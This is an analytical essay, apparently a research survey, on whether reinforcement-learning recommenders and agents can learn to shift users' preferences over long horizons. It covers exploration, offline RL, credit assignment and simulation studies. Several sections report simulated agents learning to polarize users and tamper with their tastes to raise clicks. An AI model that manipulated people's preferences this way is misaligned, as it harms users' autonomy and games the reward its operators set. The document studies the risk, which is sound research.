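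Now consider a learner that explores by flipping a coin at each step. An influencing first step costs 1, and it leads to the bonus only if the next nine flips all come up "influence", which has a probability of 1/512. The expected cost of those later flips is the same whichever way the agent starts, so it cancels out of the comparison. The first step is worth

$$-1+\frac{100}{512}\approx -0.80.$$

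A greedy learner therefore rejects the first step and misses a plan worth 90. More data would not help, because −0.80 is the correct value of that step for an agent that chooses at random afterwards. With the same bonus, the learner finds the plan if the series has at most seven steps and misses it if the series is longer. The first step is worth about +0.56 in a seven-step series and −0.22 in an eight-step one. These limits assume only two kinds of content. If there were ten kinds and only one influenced the user, a learner that chose at random would find a two-step series but only break even on a three-step one.

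Lookahead helps little. If the agent searches $k$ steps exhaustively, the best influencing start is worth $-k+100/2^{10-k}$, which first becomes positive at $k=6$, where it is +0.25. Only one random completion in sixteen then earns the bonus, so distinguishing +0.25 from 0 by two standard errors takes more than 30,000 episodes for that sequence alone. Trying every ten-step sequence once would take only 1,024 episodes.

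The problem comes from the penalty on each step. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied tasks such as math problems for language models, where steps carry no penalty and the only reward is a right-or-wrong score at the end. They prove that acting greedily on the random policy's values is always optimal in such tasks, provided the tasks are deterministic and no two sequences lead to the same state. Random play never succeeds from a dead end, so any action with a value above zero keeps success possible. In the illustration, the first step would be worth about +0.2 if it carried no penalty. The learner would need around 2,000 episodes to establish this, but the value would have the right sign. A penalty of 0.2 per step is enough to make it negative.

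### Easier routes to the same shift

The plan in the illustration is a *threshold shift*, a preference change that yields reward only after a whole series of influencing steps. In a *gradual shift*, every influencing step yields some reward. Suppose each of the ten steps adds 10 of later reward by itself, instead of all ten together unlocking 100. The full plan still nets 90, but the first step is now worth −1 + 10 = +9 whatever the agent does next, and a coin-flipping learner finds it at once. A much smaller early reward can also be enough. If each step adds 0.9 by itself and completing the series adds the remaining 91, the first step is worth about +0.08 to that learner, just above zero.

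The starting policy matters as much as the shape of the payoff. Suppose the policy already shows influencing content with probability 0.8, perhaps because that content was once popular, or because the policy is a language model that learned from human writing how people persuade each other. The probability that the next nine steps all influence the user is then $0.8^9$, or about 0.13, and the first step of the ten-step plan is worth about +12.

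| Steps in the series | Net value of the full plan | First step under coin flips | First step if the policy influences with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | +5.3 | +40 |
| 7 | 93 | +0.56 | +25 |
| 8 | 92 | −0.22 | +20 |
| 10 | 90 | −0.80 | +12 |
| 21 | 79 | −1.00 | +0.15 |
| 22 | 78 | −1.00 | −0.08 |

For a series of ten steps, the break-even probability of influencing at each step is about 0.6. Learning makes influence rarer if the policy is below that probability and more frequent if it is above, and more frequent influence makes each influencing step more valuable. A policy that influences with probability 0.5 at each step completes the series once in 1,024 episodes on average, while one that influences with probability 0.3 completes it about once in 170,000.

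In their deterministic tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues also started PPO from pretrained policies in 82 cases. The effective horizon, recalculated with the pretrained policy in place of random play, accurately predicted the change in the number of timesteps PPO needed. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a similar lower bound for language models. Within the class of algorithms it considers, the more rarely the starting model produces good responses, the more responses an algorithm must sample, up to a limit set by how closely training keeps the model to its starting point.

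Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes the same feedback for a single choice among three actions. The update to an action is proportional to its probability times its advantage, so if two actions earn the same reward, the one that starts out more likely comes to dominate. If one action earns more but starts out rare, training can settle on the other action first and switch later, given enough updates. That switch depends on the better action having a positive advantage, but the first step of the ten-step plan has a negative advantage when the learner chooses by coin flip, so further updates make that step rarer.

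Most algorithms can get around this because they update all steps together, whereas GORP settles the first step before it considers the later ones. An agent that has influenced the user three times in a row by chance should carry on, since the fourth step is worth −1 + 100/64, or about +0.56. If the learner's state records such streaks and it learns to continue whenever it reaches three, the first step becomes worth more than 20. But only one episode in eight reaches three in a row at first, and that share shrinks as the learner gives up on the early steps. Users who arrive partway through the series could supply the missing episodes. Someone who has already seen seven such items on another platform needs only three more, and the learner can easily find a series that short.

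### Searching on purpose

A learner can also explore in cleverer ways than choosing actions at random. The standard test, the "deep sea" problem from *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), closely resembles the ten-step plan. A boat starts in the top left corner of an $N\times N$ grid. At each step it moves down one row and either left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the boat opens the chest in the bottom right corner only if it goes right every time. The chest holds either treasure or a bomb.

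An agent that maximizes its current estimate of reward never opens the chest, because the trip is sure to lose reward and the contents are worth nothing on average. Random exploration takes about $2^N$ episodes on a grid of size $N$, which is more than $10^{15}$ when $N$ is 50. An optimistic agent assumes there is treasure until it sees otherwise, so it keeps heading for the chest and needs at most $N$ episodes. It accepts a series of losses to reach a place where it can learn something, a behavior that Osband and colleagues call deep exploration.

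Experiments with neural networks show a similar gap. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a plain actor-critic policy gradient method could not get past a depth of about 14 in 100,000 episodes. A version that sought out uncertainty reached the goal at depth 250 in 99 of 100 runs of a million episodes each. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) pulled the values of randomly chosen states toward an optimistic level, and its agent reliably solved grids up to size 50.

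These methods depend on the agent recognizing when it has reached a new state. In deep sea, each square has its own label, but a recommender has to infer a user's state from clicks. If its records do not distinguish a user who has seen nine influencing items from one who has seen two, these methods give it no reason to try a tenth. A company would also have to tolerate long runs of content that its users like less. Osband and colleagues called random perturbation the most widely used exploration method in reinforcement learning. PPO and DQN, the algorithms in the 155-task study, both explore randomly.

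Repeating a random action for a while is a cruder way to explore, but it might suit recommenders better. If the agent in the illustration flips one coin per episode and repeats the resulting action ten times, it completes the plan in half of its episodes. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) found that this kind of exploration beat ordinary random exploration in deep sea, but not when the action that meant "right" was scrambled from square to square. Repetition can find preference shifts that come from repeated exposure to similar content, such as a single genre. It does not help with a long argument that needs a different, well-chosen message at every turn. Company experiments that keep users in fixed groups for months, like Pandora's, explore in much the same way.

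### Which preference changes are gradual?

Experiments on repetition offer some evidence about how real changes build up. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people obscure trivia statements up to 27 times and asked them a week later how true the statements were. Ratings rose with repetition, but the largest increase came from the second encounter, and each further one added less. This kind of curve is the easiest for a learner to exploit, because the early steps produce the largest gains. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with more than 31,000 participants and estimated a modest effect of 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for bias from small studies, with wide variation between studies.

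Those experiments measured belief, and believing a claim is different from wanting something new. Research on the *mere exposure effect*, the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, is more relevant, but its results are much less consistent. According to the summary in *Headlines win elections*, liking rises gradually for some kinds of stimuli and rises and then falls for others. The effect is usually reliable by about ten presentations and can reverse, especially after thirty or more.

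In *Listen, Learn, Like!*, people heard melodies 2, 8 or 32 times, and only the melodies they had heard 32 times scored significantly higher than new ones. This suggests a threshold, but the study had only 21 listeners and could easily have missed small gains at 2 and 8 hearings. In *Changing the Tune*, by contrast, people's liking for music expressing one emotion fell as they heard more of it, up to eight times. The Psychologist describes a study of faces that found substantial evidence against any overall effect of repetition on liking.

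The effect of repeated exposure also seems to depend on how much a person likes something at first. *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015) found that repeated exposure raised people's ratings of neutral and mildly pleasant smells but left ratings of unpleasant ones unchanged. If that holds beyond smells, repetition alone would do little to change the preferences of someone like Bob, who starts out hating the content.

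The most plausible example of a threshold comes from politics. *The Affective Tipping Point*, by Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson, starts from earlier findings that negative information about a favorite candidate can make voters support that candidate more. An earlier paper on the work, *The Tipping Point*, describes a simulated presidential primary in which the researchers varied how much unwelcome information people encountered. It estimates the point at which voters stop increasing their support and begin to take the bad news into account. If an agent were rewarded for turning such voters against their candidate, its first steps would increase their support, which is worse than merely giving up some immediate reward. However, the backlash may depend on the setting. A survey experiment found the result stated in its title, *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*.

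These results don't establish how often real preference shifts have thresholds. The experiments mostly used brief exposures and measured ratings, whereas a recommender can influence someone for months and is rewarded for clicks or subscriptions. The reward can also follow a different curve from the attitude. Someone may like a channel a little more with each video but subscribe only once they like it enough. An agent rewarded for subscriptions then faces a threshold, while one rewarded for clicks on the same channel may see its reward rise gradually.

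Differences between people also smooth out thresholds. Suppose the users in the illustration need from one to ten influencing steps in a row, with equal numbers needing each, and each conversion still brings 100. Coin flips often convert the users who need only one or two steps, so the first step is worth about +19 on average, even though every individual has a sharp threshold. A learner that pools data from all its users would start influencing them all. The average curves in the psychology experiments could also hide sharp individual thresholds, because they would look smooth whether everyone changed gradually or each person flipped at a different point.

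## Benchmark experiments: does more training overcome long horizons?

Exploration matters less when a company already has the data. A video platform's logs cover many people whose tastes changed over the years, along with everything the platform showed them. *Offline* reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset like this, without trying new actions. If it kept improving with more data and larger networks, a big platform could train until the policy learned from the delayed reward of shifting preferences. Park and colleagues tested how far such scaling improves offline reinforcement learning, using robot tasks rather than people.

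### A billion transitions

All four tasks are simulated. In the hardest, a robot arm has to move eight cubes one after another. In two others, the arm presses buttons to solve versions of the puzzle Lights Out, and in the fourth, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. The agent must reach a given goal in as few steps as possible, and it receives no reward for getting close.

Park and colleagues generated up to a billion transitions (records of one action and its result) per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They also removed other difficulties, for example by giving the agent exact positions instead of camera images. To check that the data covered the necessary behavior, they trained the same algorithms on versions of the tasks with fewer objects, which the algorithms could solve.

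None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cubes. Success rates often leveled off far below 100%. Enlarging one method's network 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but not on the cubes, and sometimes made performance worse. Training the largest network took eight days. Changes to the architecture, learning rate, batch size and other settings made no substantial difference.

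A billion transitions is not much data for a large platform. A million users who each watch fifty videos a day produce that many in 20 days. If the same problem affects recommenders, collecting more logs will not fix it.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues built a simpler task called combination-lock. Its states form a line, and each state has two actions, a correct one that moves the agent forward and a wrong one that sends it back to the start. Random exploration would be hopeless here, but the dataset covered the whole line evenly, so the learner only had to pass information about the goal back to the earlier states.

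The experiment compared ordinary temporal-difference learning with a version that used *n-step returns* with $n=64$, which added up 64 actual rewards, instead of one, before relying on an estimate. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 steps, the ordinary version's performance fell faster. Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, so training error alone would not have revealed that the ordinary version's values were much further from the true ones. The error in these values grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

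Shortening the horizon also helped on the robot tasks. With the same network size, n-step returns improved results on many of them. On the cubes, the agent needed a two-level policy, in which one part picks an intermediate goal and another works out how to reach it. Park and colleagues combined the two ideas in a method called SHARSA. It generates several possible intermediate goals by imitating the dataset, chooses the one with the highest estimated value, and imitates the dataset's way of getting there. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods with more than trivial success on all four tasks, but neither mastered all four.

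Shifting someone's preferences might require value estimates that span months, but not a complicated policy. For example, showing someone more of one genre is a simple policy, however long it takes to work. A long argument tailored to one person requires both.

Human behavior also makes n-step returns need more data, because each additional actual reward adds noise. In the earlier illustration, influence lowers reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 0.01 in each of the next 100 sessions, for a net gain of 0.5. With one-session corrections, a consistent error of 0.01 in the critic adds up to 1.0, twice the gain. With ten-session returns, the error adds up to only 0.1, but detecting the gain takes about 320 episodes per option instead of 32. That is still a tenth of the episodes the learner would need without a critic, so a moderate $n$ could make a slow shift considerably easier to find.

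Park and colleagues note that n-step methods assume near-optimal behavior within each short segment of the data. Platform logs could easily violate this assumption, since the old recommender may rarely have shown converted users the content they had come to like.

### What short segments leave out

Some ways of shortening the horizon remove the payoff from the data. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) proves this with three small examples. In the simplest, an agent chooses left or right and then moves along a corridor that looks the same either way. Left earns a reward of 1 at the end, and right earns 0. The learner sees only fixed-length segments that begin after the choice and stop before the reward. These segments are identical for both choices, so no algorithm that depends on them alone can reliably pick the better one,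 even with unlimited data.

The result is true almost by construction, since the learner sees neither the decision nor its consequence. Whether it matters depends on how companies divide their training data. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running AI agents, distinguishes a session (a continuous period of contact with a user) from an episode (one complete attempt at a task, which can span several sessions). But if a company trains a chatbot on one conversation at a time, a message in March that changes what someone wants in June gets no credit for anything that happens in June, even if the company trains on ten times as many conversations.

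Short segments can still be enough if the state records the person's tastes and the learner has a critic. One segment might show a casual viewer becoming a keen one, and another might show that keen viewers click more. The critic can link the two, even if no segment contains both the influence and its full reward. This fails in Nidadala and Guthi's third example, where two paths lead to different rewards but look identical in the learner's representation until after the segment ends. A recommender that cannot tell casual viewers from keen ones has the same problem.

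Their remaining example changes the objective. Each greedy action gives a reward of 1 and each patient action gives 0, but taking any greedy action triggers a large penalty after the segment ends. With 30 steps and a penalty of 100, always acting greedily yields 30 within the segment but −70 overall, while always acting patiently yields 0. Clickbait has this structure if it makes users lose trust later.

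Slow influence has the opposite structure. In the illustration, a learner without a critic would favor the influencing action only if its data segments covered more than 50 later sessions. Cutting data into short segments can therefore keep a system from learning slow preference shifts and make quick manipulation look better than it is.

### How much one episode can teach

Many methods for training language models have no critic and score each attempt only once, as a pass or a fail. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, calculated a limit on what such a score can teach in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its result carries

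$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. A result that the learner could have predicted carries less. For example, a policy that flips coins completes the ten-step plan from the previous section once in 1,024 attempts, so learning whether an attempt succeeded provides only about 0.011 bits.

Ord estimated that reasoning models in 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, so they received at most 0.0001 bits of information per token. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, provides up to about 16 bits per token at first and about 3 later. Ord estimated that the difference is roughly a millionfold for agent tasks that take a million tokens.

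These figures are upper limits, and Ord gives several reasons not to rely on them heavily. A score with partial credit can carry more than one bit. Information about success is also almost always useful, unlike the exact wording of a discussion board comment. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning can still produce great skill at a narrow task, and that the low information rate mainly limits how broad a model's skills become. Maximizing one company's engagement figures is a fairly narrow task.

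A recommender that collects clicks every day gets more information than a pass or fail result would give it, but most of that information has nothing to do with influence. In the illustration, the return over 100 sessions differs by 0.5 between the two actions, against noise of 10. The return therefore contains only about 0.00045 bits of information about which action the agent took, so the agent needs about 2,200 episodes to get one bit.

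Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also examined how much additional training achieves in practice, by comparing charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1. Using 100 times as much computation for *inference*, when the model answers questions, raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. The same increase for reinforcement learning raised the score only about half as much, from roughly one third to two thirds. Ord estimated that OpenAI would have needed 10,000 times as much training to match the gain from inference. A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 fit this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold.

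Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because companies had spent so little on it. Once it accounts for most of the training budget, each further tenfold increase multiplies the whole budget by nearly ten. In November 2025, Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further increases became too expensive.

The research organization Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the estimate rests on slopes read from a few points in a company's charts, and argued that better algorithms can make the curve steeper. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in computation. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. Epoch AI agreed that more inference is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve, but pointed out that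 reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference would.

Epoch AI has the stronger case on the exact figure, but it does not address the one-bit limit in its reply. A steeper curve for mathematics also would not make a user respond sooner.

### Spreading one reward over many steps

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern across the papers they surveyed. As tasks get longer, a single final score gives less information about each step, so researchers construct signals for individual steps. Three methods from 2026 do this without paying people to grade every step. All three build on GRPO, which gives every step in an attempt the same credit, or on a close variant.

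Tan and colleagues assign credit in *hindsight*. After a successful attempt, their method shows the language model the final outcome and calculates the probability the model now assigns to each of its earlier actions. Actions that score above the attempt's average receive more credit. These calculations take about 8% of training time. In a simulated web shop, agents trained this way needed about 5.8 steps per attempt, compared with 7.8 for agents trained with GRPO.

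*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to answer questions by searching through documents. When the record of a search gets too long, the agent summarizes it and cites the steps that produced important evidence. The method then compares several attempts at the same question. A step that only successful attempts cite receives extra credit, and one that only failed attempts cite receives a larger penalty. A step that both kinds of attempt cite gets neither.

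*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the score of the whole attempt with a comparison of steps. When different attempts reach the same observation, such as the same web page, the method compares how well they did from there. It gives this comparison more weight when the agent assigned its own response an unusually low probability, on the theory that such moments are more likely to be real decisions.

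The table gives success rates in percent. The household and shopping results are for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Test | GRPO | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight (Tan and colleagues) | Simulated household tasks | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Hindsight | Simulated shopping | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| Granularity-adaptive credit | Simulated household tasks | 77.6 | 96.0 | 98.2 |
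| Granularity-adaptive credit | Simulated shopping | 66.1 | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| Self-Credit (Yin and colleagues) | Document search, 8 billion parameters | 27.7 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit | Document search, 32 billion parameters | 33.3 | 41.4 | 47.0 |

The gains over GRPO are large, so crediting individual steps clearly helps. The differences between the newer methods are less certain. The document-search test had only 83 questions, so the 5.6-point lead for the larger model amounts to about five questions. In the granularity-adaptive experiments, the competing methods' scores come from other papers with different training setups, and each result for the new method comes from a single trained model. Those tasks were also short, at most 50 steps for household work and 15 for shopping.

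These methods use comparisons between attempts, or the language model's existing knowledge, to decide which steps to credit. They don't obtain more information about the final outcome. When Yin and colleagues kept the citations but removed the comparisons, the smaller model's success rate fell from 40.6% to 28.9%, barely above GRPO's.

### Tasks that last a week

Agents trained partly with reinforcement learning now complete very long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this by a *time horizon*. An agent's time horizon is the number of hours a human expert would need for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half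 months later.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

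The exact lengths are uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR then had few tasks that long. Multiplying a task's length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the direction is clear, and it rules out the idea that systems trained this way cannot do long tasks.

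These results do not show that training linked a reward to decisions made throughout the preceding week. Pre-training and the software around the model also contribute to the results, and Chen and colleagues consider that software a frequent bottleneck. An agent may also combine skills it learned in much shorter episodes. Long software tasks also provide feedback along the way. In METR's example of debugging a complex system, each fix reveals new problems. A recommender that is slowly changing someone's tastes may get no feedback for weeks except slightly lower click rates.

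METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and agents did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. The article explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Only slow confirmation is necessarily a problem for preference shifts, because a computer can count clicks and subscriptions as easily as it can check a program, but they may take months to occur.

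### People cannot be reset

That wait makes it hard to copy the way companies train software agents. The granularity-adaptive experiment trained its smaller household agent with 300 updates, each based on 16 tasks with eight attempts apiece. The 38,400 attempts took roughly 31 hours, or about six minutes per update. If each attempt took 100 days with a real person, and each update had to wait for the one before it, 300 updates would take 82 years. Recruiting more people would make each update more accurate, but it wouldn't shorten the 100 days.

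A company could avoid most of the waiting by starting new groups of users every day and learning from older logs, which it could reuse for many updates. But learning from existing logs is offline reinforcement learning, where Park and colleagues found that a billion transitions did not overcome a long horizon. A method like SHARSA would help if the logs recorded people's tastes well enough and contained good examples of how to influence them.

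The company also couldn't repeat attempts from an identical starting point, as a software agent can when it tries the same bug eight times, because a person can't unread a persuasive message. It would have to compare different people who seemed alike, and the differences between them would add noise. This would particularly weaken Self-Credit, which lost most of its advantage for the smaller model without comparisons between attempts. Matching moments across users would also be difficult, because two people rarely reach the same point with the same history.

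Hindsight credit might transfer better because it uses evidence from within a single attempt to identify which steps mattered. A language model could read months of conversation with someone who eventually subscribed and pick out the messages that seem to have persuaded them. If it identified those messages correctly, training could reinforce them with far less data than a blind comparison requires. Mistakes would reinforce the wrong messages, and the overall score would correct this only slowly. Tan and colleagues tested the method on household tasks, shopping and search questions, so its accuracy in judging persuasion is unknown.

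Training on simulated users would remove the wait for long-term results and the need to find similar people to compare. A program can reset a simulated person to their original tastes, try eight approaches on identical copies and simulate a year in seconds. But the learner can discover only the ways of changing people that the simulation contains, and some of these may not work on real people.

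## Experiments with simulated users and simulated learners

In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule for how a simulated person's tastes change. That rule determines whether shifting preferences increases the agent's reward, by how much and how soon. If the agent learns to shift preferences, this shows only that its algorithm can find a strategy of the difficulty the researcher chose.

### The prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

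Krueger and colleagues began without a simulated person. Their agent played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects, and its opponent was its own previous move. The reward depended on both moves:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting raises its current reward by 1/2 but lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 reward per step, compared with −1/2 for one that always defects. Cooperating resembles influencing a user because the agent gives up some reward now to reach a situation with higher rewards, though here the higher reward comes just one step later.

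The agents learned with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, with a discount factor of 0. Such myopic agents should learn to defect, and almost all of them did.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it ranks them by their latest reward, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was as myopic as before and the rewards were the same, but the agents often cooperated when the population was large and the intervals were short. Population-based training had revealed the incentive to cooperate, meaning that the training process as a whole could now find it.

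Population-based training can produce cooperation partly because it selects agents based on rewards over a longer period than the learners optimize for. An agent that has been cooperating collects the benefit before the next ranking, so it survives. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximized total reward over each interval, cooperation also appeared, but only if the interval was longer than one step.

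Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, which needs a different explanation. Suppose five agents all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 on its first turn, so the method replaces another agent with a copy of it. Each defector earns 1/2 once and −1/2 from then on, because its own previous defection now lowers its reward. The defectors fall to the bottom of the ranking, and copies of cooperators replace them. The method never calculates a long-term return, but it still selects for cooperation because agents that cooperate now have usually cooperated before.

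Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the best one, can make the same mistake without any population. With a discount factor of 0, it ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs when the researchers started the agent in the cooperative state and gave it an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this setup, it always learned to defect.

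To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*. They ran several copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy at every step, so the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner arrived next. Cooperation fell to nearly its original level and was no longer the majority behavior in Q-learning. With ten learners swapped at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

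Running several versions of a recommender and keeping those with the best metrics is similar to population-based training. If each version serves a fixed group of users for months, a version that makes its users easier to please scores better. Reassigning users at random every day spreads that benefit across the other versions, as in context swapping.

### A news feed, and the drift that a random policy causes

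The same paper includes a simulated news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. After each recommendation, the user's interest in that type of article rises by a small fixed amount, and the simulation then rescales the user's interests so that the others shrink. Users also return more often if they were interested in the article.

The recommender was a small neural network trained only to predict the user's next click. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 of these networks with selection for accuracy every ten steps, and 20 more from the same random seeds without selection as a control. A change in a user's interests benefits the recommender when a user of that type returns, which at first happens about every ten steps, or once per selection interval.

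Selection made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically collapsing to a single type within a few hundred steps. Accuracy could explain some of this, since a recommender that has identified someone's favorite topic shows it more often. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Selection was associated with more change above 60% accuracy and less change at low accuracy. The overall pattern depended on the rule, and it required a roughly even initial mix of users and loyalty that changed faster than interests.

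Context swapping did not work here. It made no significant difference to the drift when there was selection, and it slowed learning when there was none. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies of the environment had diverged, so the best recommendations in one were wrong in another.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran this simulation with 100 random seeds and added a control that the first study lacked, a recommender that chose articles at random and never learned. Users' preferences drifted under the random recommender too, because the simulation raises users' interest in whatever they see. Drift alone therefore doesn't show that an algorithm has learned a strategy for changing people's preferences.

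They also tried removing the incentive to change users' preferences. In one version, population-based training scored each recommender as if users still had their original preferences, so changing them could not improve its ranking. The simulated users' actual preferences could still change as before. In another version, the score used the preferences that users would have developed under random recommendations. Both versions reduced the drift but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

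This comes close to separating selection from side effects. Removing the incentive removed the drift that selection for influence had produced, and the remaining drift came from showing people articles under a rule that makes every article more appealing. Farquhar and colleagues also found that context swapping only delayed the drift. It slowed learning at first but eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and they then changed users more.

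### An agent that polarizes its users

In the news feed, serving people well also means changing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, wrote a rule that separates the two. Their agent recommends 30 articles to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The user's probability of clicking depends on the source. For example, a "strong left" user starts with a probability of 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the other two kinds.

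When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the probability that they click on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the probability can't exceed 0.75. Left-wing articles have the corresponding effect on right-wing users, and centrists never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research finding that exposure to opposing political views can increase polarization. To exploit the rule, the agent has to recommend articles that the user probably won't click on.

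The agent used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, so a click at the end of the episode counted about 97% as much as a click at the start. It could see how many articles from each source it had shown and how many of those the user had clicked, but not the user's opinions. It trained on two left-wing users, two right-wing users and one centrist.

For left-wing users, the agent learned a three-phase strategy. During roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. It then showed mostly right-wing articles during the second quarter and mostly left-wing ones for the rest. It did the opposite with right-wing users and gave the centrist user the articles they already liked. It followed the same phases with users whose starting probabilities it had not seen in training. When Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the agent, it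 learned nearly the same policy each time.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering, and define it as behavior that the same training would not produce if recommendations had no effect on preferences. They compared the agent with a random recommender and with one that chose at random for ten steps and then kept using whichever source had done best. They did not train an agent on users with fixed preferences, which would have tested the definition directly. Even so, if the agent shows a run of right-wing articles to a user it has already identified as left-leaning, only the articles' effect on later left-wing clicks can explain that choice.

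The simple recommender earned about as much as the trained agent, but it also polarized people. Its ten random choices included about three articles from the opposing side on average, so it got some of the benefit of influence by accident. The similar earnings therefore don't show that influence was worth little.

The strategy was probably easy to find because its effective horizon is short, even though the shift is gradual. The main text does not give the average polarization factor, so this estimate assumes it is always 1.1. Showing a strong-left user one right-wing article then loses 0.3 clicks but adds 0.04 to the expected clicks from each later left-wing article, which makes it a net gain after eight of them. Even if the agent chose its remaining 29 recommendations at random, showing that article first would still put it about 0.04 clicks ahead.

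Under the same assumption, the best plan for this user is to show seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones. This gets about 18 clicks, while showing left-wing articles throughout gets 12. The number of clicks in an episode varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so a learner comparing the two plans directly could tell them apart after about two episodes of each.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also chose their learning algorithm because it was likely to discover the polarizing strategy. Recommender research mostly uses deep Q-learning, which estimates values with a neural network. They used a table of values, which provably converges on the optimal policy, whereas a network might have settled on a good policy that left users' preferences alone. They showed that polarizing users was optimal in this environment and that an agent could learn to do it from clicks alone. They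 left it to later work to test whether the algorithms that companies use would do the same.

### Long and short horizons compared

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used a neural network trained with PPO. They compared two agents that differed only in the discount factor, which was 0.99 for one and 0 for the other. Each agent made ten recommendations per user.

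In their simulation, each user's taste and each item is a direction on a circle. Users find an item more engaging the closer its direction is to their taste. After seeing a feed, a user expects future feeds to contain even more of whatever dominated it, and tends to adopt tastes that such feeds would satisfy. Users' tastes start at around 130 degrees. Their choices are more consistent when their tastes are near 80 or 270 degrees, and most consistent near 270. A recommender can get more engagement from users who choose consistently, so it can increase engagement by shifting users' tastes toward those two points.

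The long-horizon agent drove users' tastes toward 270 degrees and earned an engagement of 7.49 out of 10. The myopic agent pushed them in the same direction, but much less strongly, and earned 5.71. Under the control, a random recommender, tastes drifted toward 80 degrees. When Carroll and colleagues scored the chosen items by users' initial tastes, the long-horizon agent's items were worth −0.08 and the myopic agent's 1.99, so the extra engagement came from users whose tastes had changed.

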